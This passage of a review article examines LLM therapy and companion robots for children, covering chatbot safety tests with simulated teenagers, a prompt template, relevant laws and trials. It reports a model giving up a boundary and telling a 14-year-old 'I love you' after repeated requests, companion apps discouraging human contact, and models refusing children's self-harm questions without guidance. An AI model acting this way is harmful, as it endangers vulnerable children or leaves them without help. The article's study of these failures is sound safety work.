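| Encouraging or not reducing emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
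| Crossing a romantic or sexual boundary | 26% | 5% |
| Assisting dangerous substance use | 56% | 22% |
| Missing indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

The prompt worked best where it named something to avoid. Recognising an indirect sign of suicide risk is a different task, because the model has to detect that an ordinary-sounding remark is serious. *SAFE-Teen* is consistent here with the review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, which reports that chatbots now respond much better to direct statements but that other tests still find serious failures. A therapy robot's input is less reliable than these chatbots' input was, because speech recognition may garble the one remark that mattered.

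Even the improved figures for dependence need some caution, because many replies moved only from a fail to a partial pass. The share of partial passes rose from 42 to 67 per cent, so a typical reply may have stopped encouraging dependence without doing much to reduce it.

Failure rates also varied widely between chatbots. Without the added prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol failed 14.0 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.4 per cent. With it, rates ranged from 7.5 per cent for Muse Spark 1.3, at its highest reasoning setting, to 43.6 per cent for Gemini 3.6 Flash. GPT-6.1 Sol therefore failed much less often without the prompt than Gemini 3.6 Flash did with it. These are recent models, so the differences that Lalwani and Salam found have persisted as models improved.

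### What happens when the teenager keeps asking

When a simulated teenager pushed back against a refusal, the rate of diagnosing a mental health condition, which counted as a failure, rose by 11.8 percentage points without the added prompt and by 9.9 points with it. The prompt made a larger difference to failures on the dependence criterion. When the teenager turned down outside help, these rose by 17.6 points without the prompt but only 1.6 points with it.

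One conversation shows how a model can abandon a limit after repeated requests. A 14-year-old who had talked to a chatbot every night for about ten months asked it to say that it loved them. The model, GPT-5.6 Luna with no added prompt, explained kindly that it had no feelings and suggested telling someone they trusted about the nightly conversations. At the third request, the model offered the words as pretence, and at the seventh it simply wrote "I love you." The first reply was good, and Lalwani and Salam's test would have ended there. A child with a companion robot at home can repeat the request every evening while petting the robot.

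Some chatbots' written reasoning helps to explain such failures. When the reasoning identified a risk but did not plan everything the situation required, the reply failed 58 per cent of the time, not much less than the 66 per cent when it did not identify the risk. With a full plan, the failure rate was 14 per cent. In a small share of cases, the model identified the risk but deliberately skipped or delayed a necessary step, nearly always because the teenager had already refused help. Deferring to a refusal is considerate in ordinary conversation, and a prompt that asks for maximum acceptance would encourage more of it.

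Like most research of this kind, Mock and colleagues' study relied on simulated teenagers and used a language model as judge. Clinicians found the simulated teenagers realistic in the conversations they reviewed, but no real teenagers checked them. The clinicians disagreed about some replies, for example over how directly to ask about risk without introducing new worries. Different raters would probably produce different percentages, but the drop from 54 to 15 per cent is too large for this to explain it.

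Companion products do even worse. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) simulated 960 conversations with people in a suicidal crisis, including a teenage boy and a teenage girl. The companion apps Character.AI and Replika averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation, such as discouraging human contact or treating a danger as minor. General-purpose chatbots averaged 5.0, and the best of them, Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 1.4. The apps and chatbots also differ in their underlying models and commercial design, so the friendly role may account for only part of the gap. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* found that 7 of 15 companion chatbots had a policy on self-harm content, compared with all 10 general assistants.

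### Younger children and unsafe adults

Most therapy robots are for children younger than these teenagers. Arif and colleagues' questions, written for ages 7 to 11, come closest to that age group, and the replies show that a model can also fail by being too cautious. When nothing in the question indicated that a child was asking, 84 per cent of the replies about self-harm and mental health refused without giving adequate guidance. Such a refusal avoids harmful content but leaves the child without help, so a robot that refused every difficult subject would be no safer for a child in real trouble.

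Replies can also be too comforting. A child psychologist and another reviewer trained in psychology preferred the replies of Arif and colleagues' fine-tuned model to another model's, partly for their empathy. The reviewers still recommended less validation and clearer advice on what to do.

Arif and colleagues examined 65 replies to questions in which a parent or another relative may be hurting a child. About a quarter recommended turning to a parent or family member without checking that this person was safe, and only 31 per cent explicitly suggested an adult outside the situation. This is the most troubling result for a robot meant to support parents. The supporter role makes this mistake more likely because a robot in that role usually responds to a child's distress by involving the parent. If the child says the parent is the problem, the robot needs to name somebody else, such as a teacher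 or the therapist running the session.

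## What a robot's prompt should specify: a proposed template and the law

Some of the faults in these robots' replies may have come from gaps in their prompts. The Karlsruhe kindergarten prompt did not specify whether the robot had feelings, and the model contradicted itself when the researcher asked. MiRo-E's validation prompt set no limit on what to validate. In August 2026, Ashok, Babel and colleagues proposed an eight-part template for what a robot's prompt should cover in *Why did My Robot Just Change Personality?*. They offer it as an aid for designing and reporting on robots, not as a fixed recipe.

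### The eight parts

The last column of the table gives an invented line for a robot that helps a parent and a 6-year-old to practise emotion regulation.

| Part | What it covers | Invented line |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The robot's persona and social role | "You are Bo, a robot that helps a parent and child practise calming down." |
| Capability boundary | What the robot can sense, do, remember and look up | "You receive only written words. You cannot see faces or hear tone of voice." |
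| Transparency | What the robot tells people about being artificial and about its limits | "In your greeting, say that you are a machine and that a computer makes up your words." |
| Task | The main aim of the conversation | "Lead one breathing exercise, then help the parent to praise the child." |
| Failure protocol | What to do when something is unclear or goes wrong | "If a line makes no sense, say 'I didn't hear that properly.' After two failures, ask the parent to help." |
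| Privacy | Limits on collecting, storing and using personal data | "Do not ask for surnames, addresses or schools, and never promise to keep a secret." |
| User adaptation | How to speak to this kind of user | "The child is 6. Use two short sentences and ask one concrete question at a time." |
| Ethical red lines | Replies the robot must never give | "Never approve a plan to hurt anyone, stop eating or avoid all other people." |

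The prompt needs a capability boundary because a language model has no built-in information about the robot it speaks through. It was trained on text by people who can see and hear, so it may tell a child "I can see you're upset" when it has received only a transcript. Ashok and colleagues warn that fluent speech can imply abilities a robot lacks, especially when the robot does not look human. The transparency part covers explaining these limits to the family. If a child nods at MiRo-E instead of answering, the language model receives nothing, and the child may feel ignored unless someone has explained that the robot needs a spoken answer.

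Adapting a prompt to a child can conflict with the child's privacy. Personal details like those in ASD-Chat's prompt help the model choose a suitable topic, but if the model runs in the cloud, the system sends those details to a company with every turn of the conversation. A designer can keep much of the benefit with a line such as "The child is 6 and likes rabbits", which doesn't identify the child. Including both a name and a diagnosis would be far more sensitive.

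The paper does not rank the eight parts, but a designer should. Suppose a child asks Bo to keep a secret and then says that somebody at home hits them. A warm persona might lead the model to promise secrecy, and the task line would direct it to the parent, who may be the person hitting the child. The prompt should include a rule for such cases: "If these instructions conflict, the child's safety comes first. If someone at home may be hurting the child, name the therapist as the person to tell."

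### What published prompts leave out

Ashok and colleagues checked the prompts of ten LLM robots from the previous three years against the eight parts. The table shows their counts and how the published wording of the 2026 MiRo-E prompt compares.

| Part | Reviewed prompts that covered it | MiRo-E's published 2026 prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 9 of 10 | Yes, a rabbit-like robot facilitating a workshop |
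| Capability boundary | 0 | Names the kind of body, but no limits |
| Transparency | 0 | No |
| Task | 6 | Yes, a goal for each of the six stages |
| Failure protocol | 5 | Nothing about misheard speech |
| Privacy | 2 | No |
| User adaptation | 3 | Yes, separate styles for parent and child |
| Ethical red lines | 3 | No |

The low figure for privacy is worrying because several of the ten systems stored conversations or kept profiles of their users. None of the prompts stated what the robot could not sense or do, and none instructed it to disclose that it used an LLM.

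The sample was small and hand-picked, and a single robot changes a result by 10 percentage points. Something missing from a prompt may also be covered elsewhere. Researchers can tell participants about the language model before a session, and training can replace some instructions in fine-tuned models, which three of the ten systems used. But the review included only studies that reported how they designed their prompts, so we can't tell from it how many others reported nothing.

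The template also cannot come entirely from the review, because two of its eight parts appeared in none of the reviewed prompts. Ashok and colleagues justify these two parts with wider research on transparency and what people expect from robots. That research gives good reasons to include them, but no evidence yet that including them improves a robot's behaviour.

MiRo-E's published prompt clearly covers three of the eight parts. The paper may not print the whole prompt, so the actual system could include some of the missing parts. Li and colleagues' 2025 prompts also focused on the robot's role and task. In the follow-up, the human operator provided some protection outside the prompt.

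### Experts' doubts about robot personas

Ashok and colleagues also discussed robot personas with 27 experts at a workshop during a 2025 robotics conference. Most had at least five years' experience in human-robot interaction. They split into three groups, and each group completed one questionnaire together, so the survey produced only three sets of answers. The paper does not mention any parents, children or practising therapists among the participants.

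The experts questioned whether giving a robot a persona is always a good idea, though they did not reject personas. One group agreed that a model could produce companion-like behaviour but asked whether this was desirable.

They also doubted that people reliably recognise a robot's personality. One group said that users often miss subtle cues and that neurodiversity might affect what they notice. Another thought that only extremes were clear, such as a neurotic Roomba (a robot vacuum cleaner). The designer of a therapy robot may therefore exaggerate its persona so that every child understands it, but exaggerated sadness is more likely to worry the children who would have noticed a subtler version.

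The expert groups disagreed about deception. One called it part of robot design, while another wanted more care with prompts for vulnerable people and asked how anyone would check those prompts. The experts also said a prompt alone cannot keep a persona stable over months, because the model needs a record of earlier meetings and their order.

Ashok and colleagues report no tests of the template with users. They supply two complete sample prompts, an online demo and the code, and leave tests with different robots to future work. The closest evidence comes from Mock and colleagues' prompt for simulated teenagers, which covered several of the same parts. It made the chatbots safer overall, but no better at noticing indirect signs of suicide risk. A robot with all eight parts in its prompt could therefore still fail to notice that a child is in serious trouble.

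Researchers could test the template fairly easily by running the same robot with a short persona prompt and with the eight-part version, then counting unsafe answers, overlong replies and false claims about the robot's abilities. They should include small local models, which may struggle to follow so many instructions at once.

### What needs more than a prompt

A prompt influences what the robot says, but several parts of the template also depend on other software or on people.

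A prompt alone can't control what a robot remembers. A language model keeps nothing from one session to the next unless the software saves it and adds it to a later prompt. Without that storage, an instruction to "remember what the child likes" has no effect in later sessions, and an instruction to "forget what the child told you" doesn't delete anything that was saved. If a robot promises to forget a secret, the promise may be false, because a recording could still be on a server.

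A privacy instruction in the prompt can stop the robot from asking which school a child attends, but the child may still mention it. If speech is transcribed online, the recording is sent over the internet before the prompt has any effect. Protection therefore has to start earlier, and someone has to decide how long to keep the data and who can access it.

The red lines need a separate check because a model may not follow its instructions. A filter can check each reply before the speech synthesiser reads it aloud, and replace any that crosses a red line with a fixed sentence such as "Let's ask a grown-up about that." This adds some delay, and it works only if the filter checks the whole reply, not just whether it contains a warning. Limits on word count or session length are easier because ordinary code can enforce them exactly.

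The failure protocol depends on the speech recogniser. Misheard words often form a normal sentence, so the model may not detect the error. An error note like ASD-Chat's helps only when the recogniser detects its own failure. The prompt also can't control pauses. Telling the model to give a child 10 seconds to answer does nothing if another program ends the turn after two seconds.

Finally, the prompt can tell the model to call for help, but someone must be available to respond. The model could output an alert code, much as it outputs MiRo-E's behaviour codes, and the software could then message the therapist's tablet. The therapist should still watch for signs the model misses. When a robot is used at home, there may be nobody in the room to take over.

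### Which laws apply to these robots

Some parts of the template are now legal duties. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025) regulates companion chatbots. In September 2026, the state added SB 867, on toys, and SB 1119, on children's safety. Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (House Bill 1806) restricts AI in therapy. The EU's AI Act has rules on disclosure, the exploitation of vulnerable people and emotion recognition.

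| Law | In force | Robot used under a therapist | Robot sold for the home |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Since January 2026 | Probably covered if it can sustain a relationship | Covered if it is a companion |
| California SB 867 | Probably from January 2027 | Sale banned if it counts as a toy with a companion chatbot | Same |
| California SB 1119 | Main duties from July 2027 | Same scope as SB 243, with no exception for supervised therapy | Covered if it is a companion |
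| Illinois Act | Since August 2025 | Therapeutic conversation banned | Covered if the seller offers therapy |
| EU rule on disclosure | Since August 2026 | Covered | Covered |
| EU ban on exploiting vulnerability | Since February 2025 | Covered | Covered |
| EU rules on emotion recognition | Partly since February 2025 | Banned in schools unless for medical or safety reasons, otherwise regulated | Regulated, but not banned |

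### California's rules for companions and toys

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. It exempts customer service bots, some video game characters and simple voice assistants, but not therapy tools. A robot that talks with a child every week and asks about last week's worry would probably count as a companion chatbot. MiRo-E, used in a single workshop, is a harder case, although the definition depends on what a system can do rather than how often a family uses it.

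The law came into force on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending the California Business and Professions Code*. It applies to the operator, meaning whoever makes the chatbot platform available to users in the state. This could be the robot's supplier or perhaps a clinic. Operators must publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also tell the user that they are talking to AI.

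A sentence in the robot's greeting could provide that disclosure. Referral is harder with a 6-year-old, who is unlikely to call a hotline, so a therapy robot should alert an adult as well. SB 243 also requires a reminder to take a break every three hours, an interval far too long to matter in a therapy session.

SB 1119 replaces these duties for minors with much stricter ones, but it seems to leave a six-month gap. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the bill deletes the old duties without setting a date, so the deletion should take effect on 1 January 2027, as is usual for California laws. Most of the new duties start on 1 July. The general disclosure rule remains, but it covers only chatbots that a reasonable person might mistake for a human. Between those dates, the operator of an animal-like robot may therefore have no duty under these two laws to tell a child that the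 robot is an AI.

From July, the new law limits children by default to one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these settings. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a companion from claiming that it can feel emotion or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support. Pip, the invented best friend, would be hard to defend under these rules. A "vulnerable" MiRo-E could have the same problem if it told a child that it was sad, though it is unclear whether a lowered head and a sigh count as a claim.

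Another default turns off memory of earlier conversations, with exceptions for safety and a user's preferences. The workshop experts thought a stable persona needs memory, but the same memory could help a child become attached to the robot. Leaving the choice to a parent is a reasonable compromise, provided the parent understands what the robot will store.

Clinics may find SB 1119's rule on treatment the most restrictive. Operators must try to prevent a companion from diagnosing or treating a child's mental or behavioural health. The rule exempts products that are designed for that purpose, regulated as medical devices by the US Food and Drug Administration, and covered by federal health privacy law. It makes no exception for a robot that works under a therapist.

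*California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the statute itself gives operators a choice. If the threat is credible and imminent, the operator can either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child to a crisis helpline. It should not notify the parent if doing so could put the child at risk of serious harm. This exception is important for children whose parents may be hurting them.

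California's toy law is simpler. Until January 2031, the text in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) bans the manufacture and sale of toys that include a companion chatbot. The text gives no start date, so the ban probably applies from January 2027 too. It defines a toy as any physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16.

The ban followed reports of dangerous products, including AI plush toys that explained how to light matches and find knives (Wiener, 2026, *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology*). The president of Children Now, the advocacy group that sponsored the bill, said in a California Senate press release that the bill would give the state time to get safety standards right.

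The ban probably covers most talking companions sold for children's bedrooms. It restricts making and selling such toys, not using them, so a therapist could keep using a robot bought earlier. Selling new ones to clinics may be difficult, because the law has no exemption for therapy. A supplier would have to argue that its robot is not for play, even if the therapy involves games.

### Illinois bans the conversation itself

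The Illinois Act has been in force since 1 August 2025. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work and preparing records. If AI records or transcribes a session, they need written consent from the patient or, for a child, from a legal representative. Therapists may not allow AI to "directly interact with clients in any form of therapeutic communication". The Act's definition of therapeutic communication includes offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress.

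This rules out most of what MiRo-E does. If a licensed therapist in Illinois used it to help a distressed child and the robot said "That sounds frustrating", the therapist would almost certainly have broken the law. The definition also covers non-verbal communication, so even a comforting tail wag might count. Watching the session and being ready to pause the robot would not make its use legal. Each violation can cost up to $10,000.

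The Act concerns mental and behavioural health, so it should not affect a robot that only teaches new words, like ELLA. The Act's list of licensed professionals leaves out physicians, so it is less clear how the law applies to a child psychiatrist.

The wording of a home robot's advertisement matters a great deal because the Act bars anyone from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. A company that sells a robot as therapy for anxious children would break the law, while one that sells the same robot as a cuddly friend might not. The Act also exempts self-help and educational materials that do not claim to be therapy.

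The Act has a reasonable aim, which *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), from the state's professional regulator, IDFPR, describes as protecting patients from unregulated AI. A family may also trust a robot more when a therapist recommends it, so a mistake in a clinic could do more damage. But the Act blocks the robot in clinics, where a trained adult could correct it, and may allow children to use it alone at home. Permitting closely supervised trials would protect children better and produce the evidence that is still missing.

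### Disclosure, vulnerability and emotion recognition in the EU

The AI Act requires companies that supply conversational AI to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious in the circumstances. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but kept its general start date of 2 August (FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). Adults will see that MiRo-E is a robot, but they may not know whether a program or a hidden person is choosing its words, and a 4-year-old may think it is alive. Clearly stating at the start that the robot uses AI is therefore safer than relying on the exception, whether in a clinic or at home.

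The Act also requires AI-generated audio and text to be marked. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for systems already on the market before August. These marks allow software to detect AI output, so they do not inform the child.

Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age or disability, but only if it seriously distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban probably doesn't cover a robot that looks sad until a child strokes it. It might cover one whose sad look kept a lonely child from sleeping or seeing friends night after night, even if its designers never intended this. A therapist's involvement would not exempt the robot, but it should make such harm less likely.

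The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a person's face or voice. MiRo-E's language model reads a transcript, so it probably falls outside this definition even when it guesses that a child is angry. Adding the camera or body sensors that Li and colleagues suggest for future versions would bring it within the definition. Illinois's ban on letting AI "detect emotions or mental states" in therapy isn't limited to biometric data, so it could also cover guesses from text.

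In the EU, the rules also depend on where the robot is used. The AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions unless it serves medical or safety purposes. A kindergarten could not use a robot that infers emotions from children's faces just to make its chat more engaging, but a therapy robot in a school might qualify for the medical exception. Clinics may use emotion recognition but must inform the people it observes. Parents using a robot at home have no such duty, because the Act excludes personal use, so a child might not be told unless the supplier has the robot explain it.

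Emotion recognition systems also count as high-risk, which brings further duties such as risk management and human oversight. The July amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. AKOS gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as toys and medical devices.

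## Controlled trials of scripted and LLM robots

Neither MiRo-E study compared the robot with anything else. *Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder* (David, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised trials that compared robot-assisted therapy with standard treatment, in 69 and 63 autistic children. In both trials, the children did about as well with a robot as with standard treatment. The robots followed scripts and used no language model. The work dates from DREAM, a European project that ended in 2019.

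### The same exercises with a robot or a person

The first trial took place in a clinical setting, with children aged 4.4 on average. *The DREAM Dataset* (Billing, Belpaeme and colleagues, 2020) describes what is evidently the same trial. Between March 2017 and August 2018, researchers in Romania randomly assigned 70 children to practise with a Nao robot or a human partner. Both groups did applied behaviour analysis, a structured therapy that breaks a skill into small steps and rewards each correct response.

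In an imitation exercise, for example, the partner waved goodbye and asked the child to do the same. A child who copied the wave got praise, and one who didn't was invited to try again. After three failed attempts, a therapist helped. For joint attention, the partner pointed and looked at a picture while saying "look", then dropped the word and finally the pointing, leaving only the partner's gaze for the child to follow. For turn-taking, the child had to keep their hands off a shared touchscreen while the partner made a move.

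Nao followed its script automatically. Cameras around the table tracked the child's gaze and movements, and software assessed whether the child had done what Nao asked. A therapist sat behind the child to check these assessments and change the robot's response if necessary. This is supervised autonomy as Esteban and colleagues described it. Another therapist sat at the side of the table, so each session still occupied two therapists even though the robot had taken over the partner's part in the exercise.

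The second trial used a much simpler set-up intended for schools or homes. *DREAM Lite* (Mazel and Matu, 2019) describes what was evidently this version of the system, which had no external cameras. The therapist controlled Nao from a tablet while working with the child. This is closer to Wizard of Oz operation but needs only one adult.

David and colleagues found equivalent outcomes in both trials. The Star's *Robots are teaching autistic children social skills and it's actually working* (2026) reports that children in the first trial were also significantly more engaged with the robot, measured by smiling and eye contact. In the second, children imitated a robot better than they imitated a person.

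### What "equivalent" means

In an equivalence trial, researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference between two treatments that they would consider unimportant. They then calculate a confidence interval, usually 90 per cent, for the true difference. If the whole interval lies within the margin in both directions, they call the treatments equivalent. This is a stricter test than finding no significant difference, which happens easily when a trial is small.

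The size of the trial limits how small the margin can be. With 69 children in two nearly equal groups, a simple comparison gives an interval that extends about 1.67 × √(1/34 + 1/35), or 0.40 standard deviations, on each side of the observed difference. Even if both groups had the same average score, the trial could not rule out a true difference just under 0.4 standard deviations, which would put the average child in the better group ahead of about 66 per cent of the other group. Adjusting for the children's starting scores can narrow the interval, but a trial this size cannot show that a robot and a therapist are interchangeable.

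What equivalence shows about the robot also depends on how well the standard treatment worked. Neither trial had a group without therapy, a limitation that David and colleagues acknowledge. Byford's *Robot-assisted therapy may help kids with autism* reports that the children's symptoms and skills improved as much with the robot as with conventional treatment. But 4-year-olds learn a lot in a few weeks even without therapy, and they may score higher the second time they take a test.

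The small amount of therapy makes this a serious concern. Billing and colleagues write that applied behaviour analysis has to be intensive and extensive to be effective, yet their recordings amount to only about five hours per child. The treatment normally takes far longer, so the robot and the therapist may have had similar results because neither had time to achieve much.

The published accounts of the first trial also differ. David and colleagues count 69 children and 12 sessions, while Billing and colleagues count 61 children and eight therapy sessions. The registration, Babes-Bolyai University's *The Efficacy of Robot-enhanced Therapy for Children With Autism Spectrum Disorders*, also lists eight sessions. Nine children left after the first assessment, which would explain most of the difference in the number of children if the later analysis included them. The 12 sessions may include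 assessments.

The discrepancy over the second trial matters more. David and colleagues say they compared the robot with standard treatment, but Mazel and Matu describe the other children as being on a waiting list and continuing their usual special education for two weeks. If "standard treatment" means this ordinary schooling, an equivalent outcome is disappointing, because adding the robot made no important difference. The children would also have had only three half-hour therapy sessions, since two of the five were assessments. If the researchers later switched to a comparison with therapist-led exercises, the result would mean much the same as in the first trial.

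### Does more engagement help?

A child who enjoys therapy is easier to work with and may be more willing to come back. But in the first trial, the extra smiling and eye contact did not lead to better outcomes than conventional therapy. Meng, Fan and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Engagement Is Not Transfer*, a study of a robot in autistic children's homes. Mazel and Matu's plan to test skills with a human partner was a good one, because a child who imitates Nao well has not necessarily learned to imitate other children.

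*Robot-assisted therapy improves communication in autistic children* (Hedrih, 2025) reports a more favourable result from another trial. Children who had robot therapy improved more in communication and social interaction than children who had a comparable programme with a human therapist, and more than a control group. This suggests that a robot can do better than a therapist, though one such result is not enough to show that it usually does.

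David and colleagues also see robots as a way of "reducing the human workload that traditional therapies impose". The first trial offers little support for this because its set-up used two therapists. The tablet version is more promising, although the therapist has to operate a robot as well as look after a child. Staff hours per child, including preparation and repairs, would be a fairer measure of workload.

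### Why the result does not carry over to open conversation

The first trial kept the exercises and feedback the same in both groups and changed the partner. This is good experimental design, but it means the result applies to a robot that delivers a fixed programme. If a language model generates its own questions and advice, the treatment varies from child to child.

An LLM robot would also make different errors. When Nao misjudged a wave, it might have asked a child to repeat a correct movement, and the therapist could fix this by pressing a button. An LLM robot that misunderstands a child's remark about home could give harmful advice in a friendly voice. We can't tell from the two trials how often this would happen or whether a supervisor could stop it in time.

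They do support a more limited use of language models. A designer could keep the imitation exercise and its rules for success unchanged, and use the model only to vary the praise or respond briefly when a child talks about something else. ELLA similarly combined prepared stories with live conversation.

### A robot, a chatbot and a worksheet

*LLM-Powered Socially Assistive Robot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (Kian, Zong and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison involving an LLM robot, studied university students rather than children. It gave 38 students therapy homework over 15 days. Fourteen used a robot, 12 used a text chatbot with the same language model, and 12 filled in online worksheets. The model was GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. The researchers published a revised version in a journal in 2026.

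Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) teaches people to notice unhelpful thoughts and habits and practise better ones. The students could choose between two exercises each day. In cognitive restructuring, a student might start with "I failed a quiz, so I'll fail the whole course", look for evidence against it and arrive at a fairer thought. The other exercise helped students identify a problem, work out what triggered it and find a way to cope.

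The worksheets had fixed questions for each exercise. The prompt for the robot and chatbot was much less structured. It described cognitive restructuring in one sentence and told the model, "You are a therapist who uses cognitive restructuring to help your patient", so the model had to supply the steps itself. Kian and colleagues had also tried including sample conversations in the prompt, but the model kept repeating phrases from them whatever the student was talking about.

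Two clinicians read about a tenth of the LLM conversations. The model usually began the chosen exercise properly, then moved away from it to explain something or discuss what was holding the student back. The clinicians thought this resembled ordinary therapy. These departures also make the comparison harder to interpret, because the students with worksheets did the whole exercise as written, while what the other students did depended on the model's responses.

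The prompt covers identity and task but little else from Ashok and colleagues' template. Neither the robot nor the chatbot kept anything from earlier sessions, yet both sometimes implied that they did, and the robot made remarks such as "Let's talk about this next time." Some students believed it would remember them. Adding a line to the prompt saying that the model had no memory between sessions might have prevented this.

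The robot, called Blossom, had a grey crocheted cover and cost about $450 to build, including its small computer. It moved its head up and down as if breathing slowly and read the model's replies aloud. Students typed their answers because the seven speech recognition programs the researchers tested worked poorly with the students' range of accents. Typing prevented the robot from mishearing students, a problem that a robot for small children cannot avoid.

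### What the students gained

Students had to do an exercise every day for the first eight days and could choose whether to continue during the last seven. They filled in a questionnaire about general psychological distress at the start and end, and rated their anxiety before and after each session.

| Result | Robot | Chatbot | Worksheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress score, day 1 to day 15 (lower is better) | 67.4 to 58.6 | 53.5 to about 51.8 | 64.1 to 46.3 |
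| Required days with a significant fall in anxiety | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Anxiety after a session, relative to worksheets | 6.3 points lower | 6.7 points lower | – |
| Average number of optional days used | 2.1 of 7 | 3.7 of 7 | 1.1 of 7 |

The final distress score for the chatbot group is derived from the averages for all students and for the other two groups. The third row comes from a statistical model that accounts for students' anxiety before the session.

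Distress fell significantly with the robot and the worksheets, but not with the chatbot. It fell most with the worksheets, by nearly 18 points, about twice as much as with the robot. Kian and colleagues suggest that working through the questions alone may have been harder but taught students more. If so, a robot that makes an exercise pleasant could also do too much of the thinking for the person.

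These results compare each group with its own starting point, which exaggerates the contrast between robot and chatbot. Distress scores fell about 7 points more with the robot, but a rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 8 points in the chatbot's favour to 22 in the robot's. The study was too small to show that either was better at reducing distress. The chatbot group also began with a lower score, so it had less room to improve.

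The anxiety results have a similar problem. Students with the robot had five good days out of eight, compared with two for those with the chatbot, but they also started the study considerably more anxious, partly because some felt nervous about using a robot. Their anxiety therefore had more room to fall once the session turned out to be harmless. When the researchers adjusted for starting anxiety, the robot and chatbot had almost the same advantage over worksheets.

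This advantage was largest for students who were generally more anxious. According to the model, a student 10 points above the average would score about 11 points lower after a robot session than after a worksheet. For a student about 14 points below the average, the advantage would disappear. This result deserves a larger test because therapy robots should help anxious people.

Some students in both LLM groups said a session had left them thinking about problems they had not been worrying about. One student complained that the robot always suggested calming down. Another followed its advice to talk to people who cared about them by going to their best friend, and dealt with problems they had been putting off.

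Every group in the study did exercises, so some of the improvement may have come from the passing of time. The researchers also excluded students with moderately severe or severe depression. A second copy of GPT-3.5 labelled each reply as problematic or not, but 26 relatively healthy adults using an LLM are far too few to establish that the system is safe, especially for vulnerable children.

### Did the robot's body make a difference?

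The students talked about the robot and the chatbot differently, although the prompt gave both the role of therapist. Several found the robot cute, and one compared it to "a friend or a pet", while a chatbot user said there was nobody there. One student remarked that such a cute robot had less authority than a licensed therapist, so here too the robot's body seems to have influenced how students saw its role more than the prompt did.

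A later analysis, *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (Kian, Zong and colleagues, 2025), found that students also opened up more to the robot. It examined conversations from 26 students, apparently the same 14 who used the robot and 12 who used the chatbot. Trained annotators marked which answers revealed personal opinions, judgements or emotions. The share of such answers rose from 27 per cent on the first day to 42 per cent on the last with the robot, but fell from 20 to 12 per cent with the chatbot. Active participation in the exercise also rose with the robot and fell with the chatbot.

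This is the clearest sign in the study that the robot added something, and the rise over two weeks suggests more than a first-day novelty effect. However, the robot's body may not have been the cause, because the robot spoke its replies while the chatbot only displayed them. A voice from a laptop might have encouraged the same openness. The experiment needed separate text, voice and robot conditions, like those Kim, Lee and Mutlu had compared.

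Students were more open with the robot but did not use it more often. In the optional week, they used the chatbot on more days than the robot, although the difference was not significant. People can also reveal more without feeling better. If a robot makes children more open too, it will collect more of their most private thoughts.

### Do robots respond like therapists?

*Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (Chiang, Laban and Gunes, 2025) compared an LLM robot's conversations with those of licensed therapists. It used 560 exchanges between 21 university students and QTrobot, the small humanoid, running GPT-3.5, and 3,512 written exchanges between therapists and people who had asked for advice online.

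A program turned each message into a list of numbers, giving similar numbers to messages with similar meanings. The researchers used these numbers to group the messages to therapists by theme, and found that about 91 per cent of the students' messages to the robot fitted one of the themes. Within matching themes, the robot's replies were close in meaning to the therapists' replies.

Students brought the robot many of the concerns that people bring to therapists, and its replies were on topic. But this kind of similarity is a poor measure of whether advice is good. "You should tell your mum" and "You shouldn't tell your mum" share a subject and nearly all their words, so a program may rate them as similar even though the wrong one could leave a child in danger.

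The two sets of conversations also arose differently. In five sessions, the robot asked students planned questions about good and bad experiences, while the therapists answered questions posted on a website, mostly by people in midlife. Both differ from a therapy session in which a professional knows the client and watches their face. Chiang and colleagues treat their analysis as a first step before clinical trials. It cannot replace a trial because it did not measure whether anybody benefited.

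### The QTrobot trial in families' homes

A longer study of QTrobot with children is due to finish by the end of 2026. The Luxembourg Institute of Health (2025) announced it with the University of Birmingham and LuxAI, which makes the robot. The study involves 69 families with autistic children aged two and a half to four and a half in the West Midlands of England. For ten months, the robot leads games and guided exercises at home, and the researchers assess the children's development and how confident parents feel about supporting them.

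Ten months at home is a far better test of everyday use than a few sessions in a clinic. It should show whether families still use the robot after the novelty wears off, and whether parents learn from it or leave their child to use it without them. The institute plans the study and analyses the data, which gives the work some independence from the company that sells the robot.

The announcement mentions neither a comparison group nor a language model. Without a comparison group, it will be hard to separate the robot's effect from normal development, because children of this age change a great deal in ten months. The guided exercises it describes, which adapt to a child's pace, fit a scripted programme, but QTrobot can also run an LLM, as it did in Chiang and colleagues' data. The published results will need to specify which software the families used and whether it changed during the study.

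### What a trial of an LLM therapy robot would need

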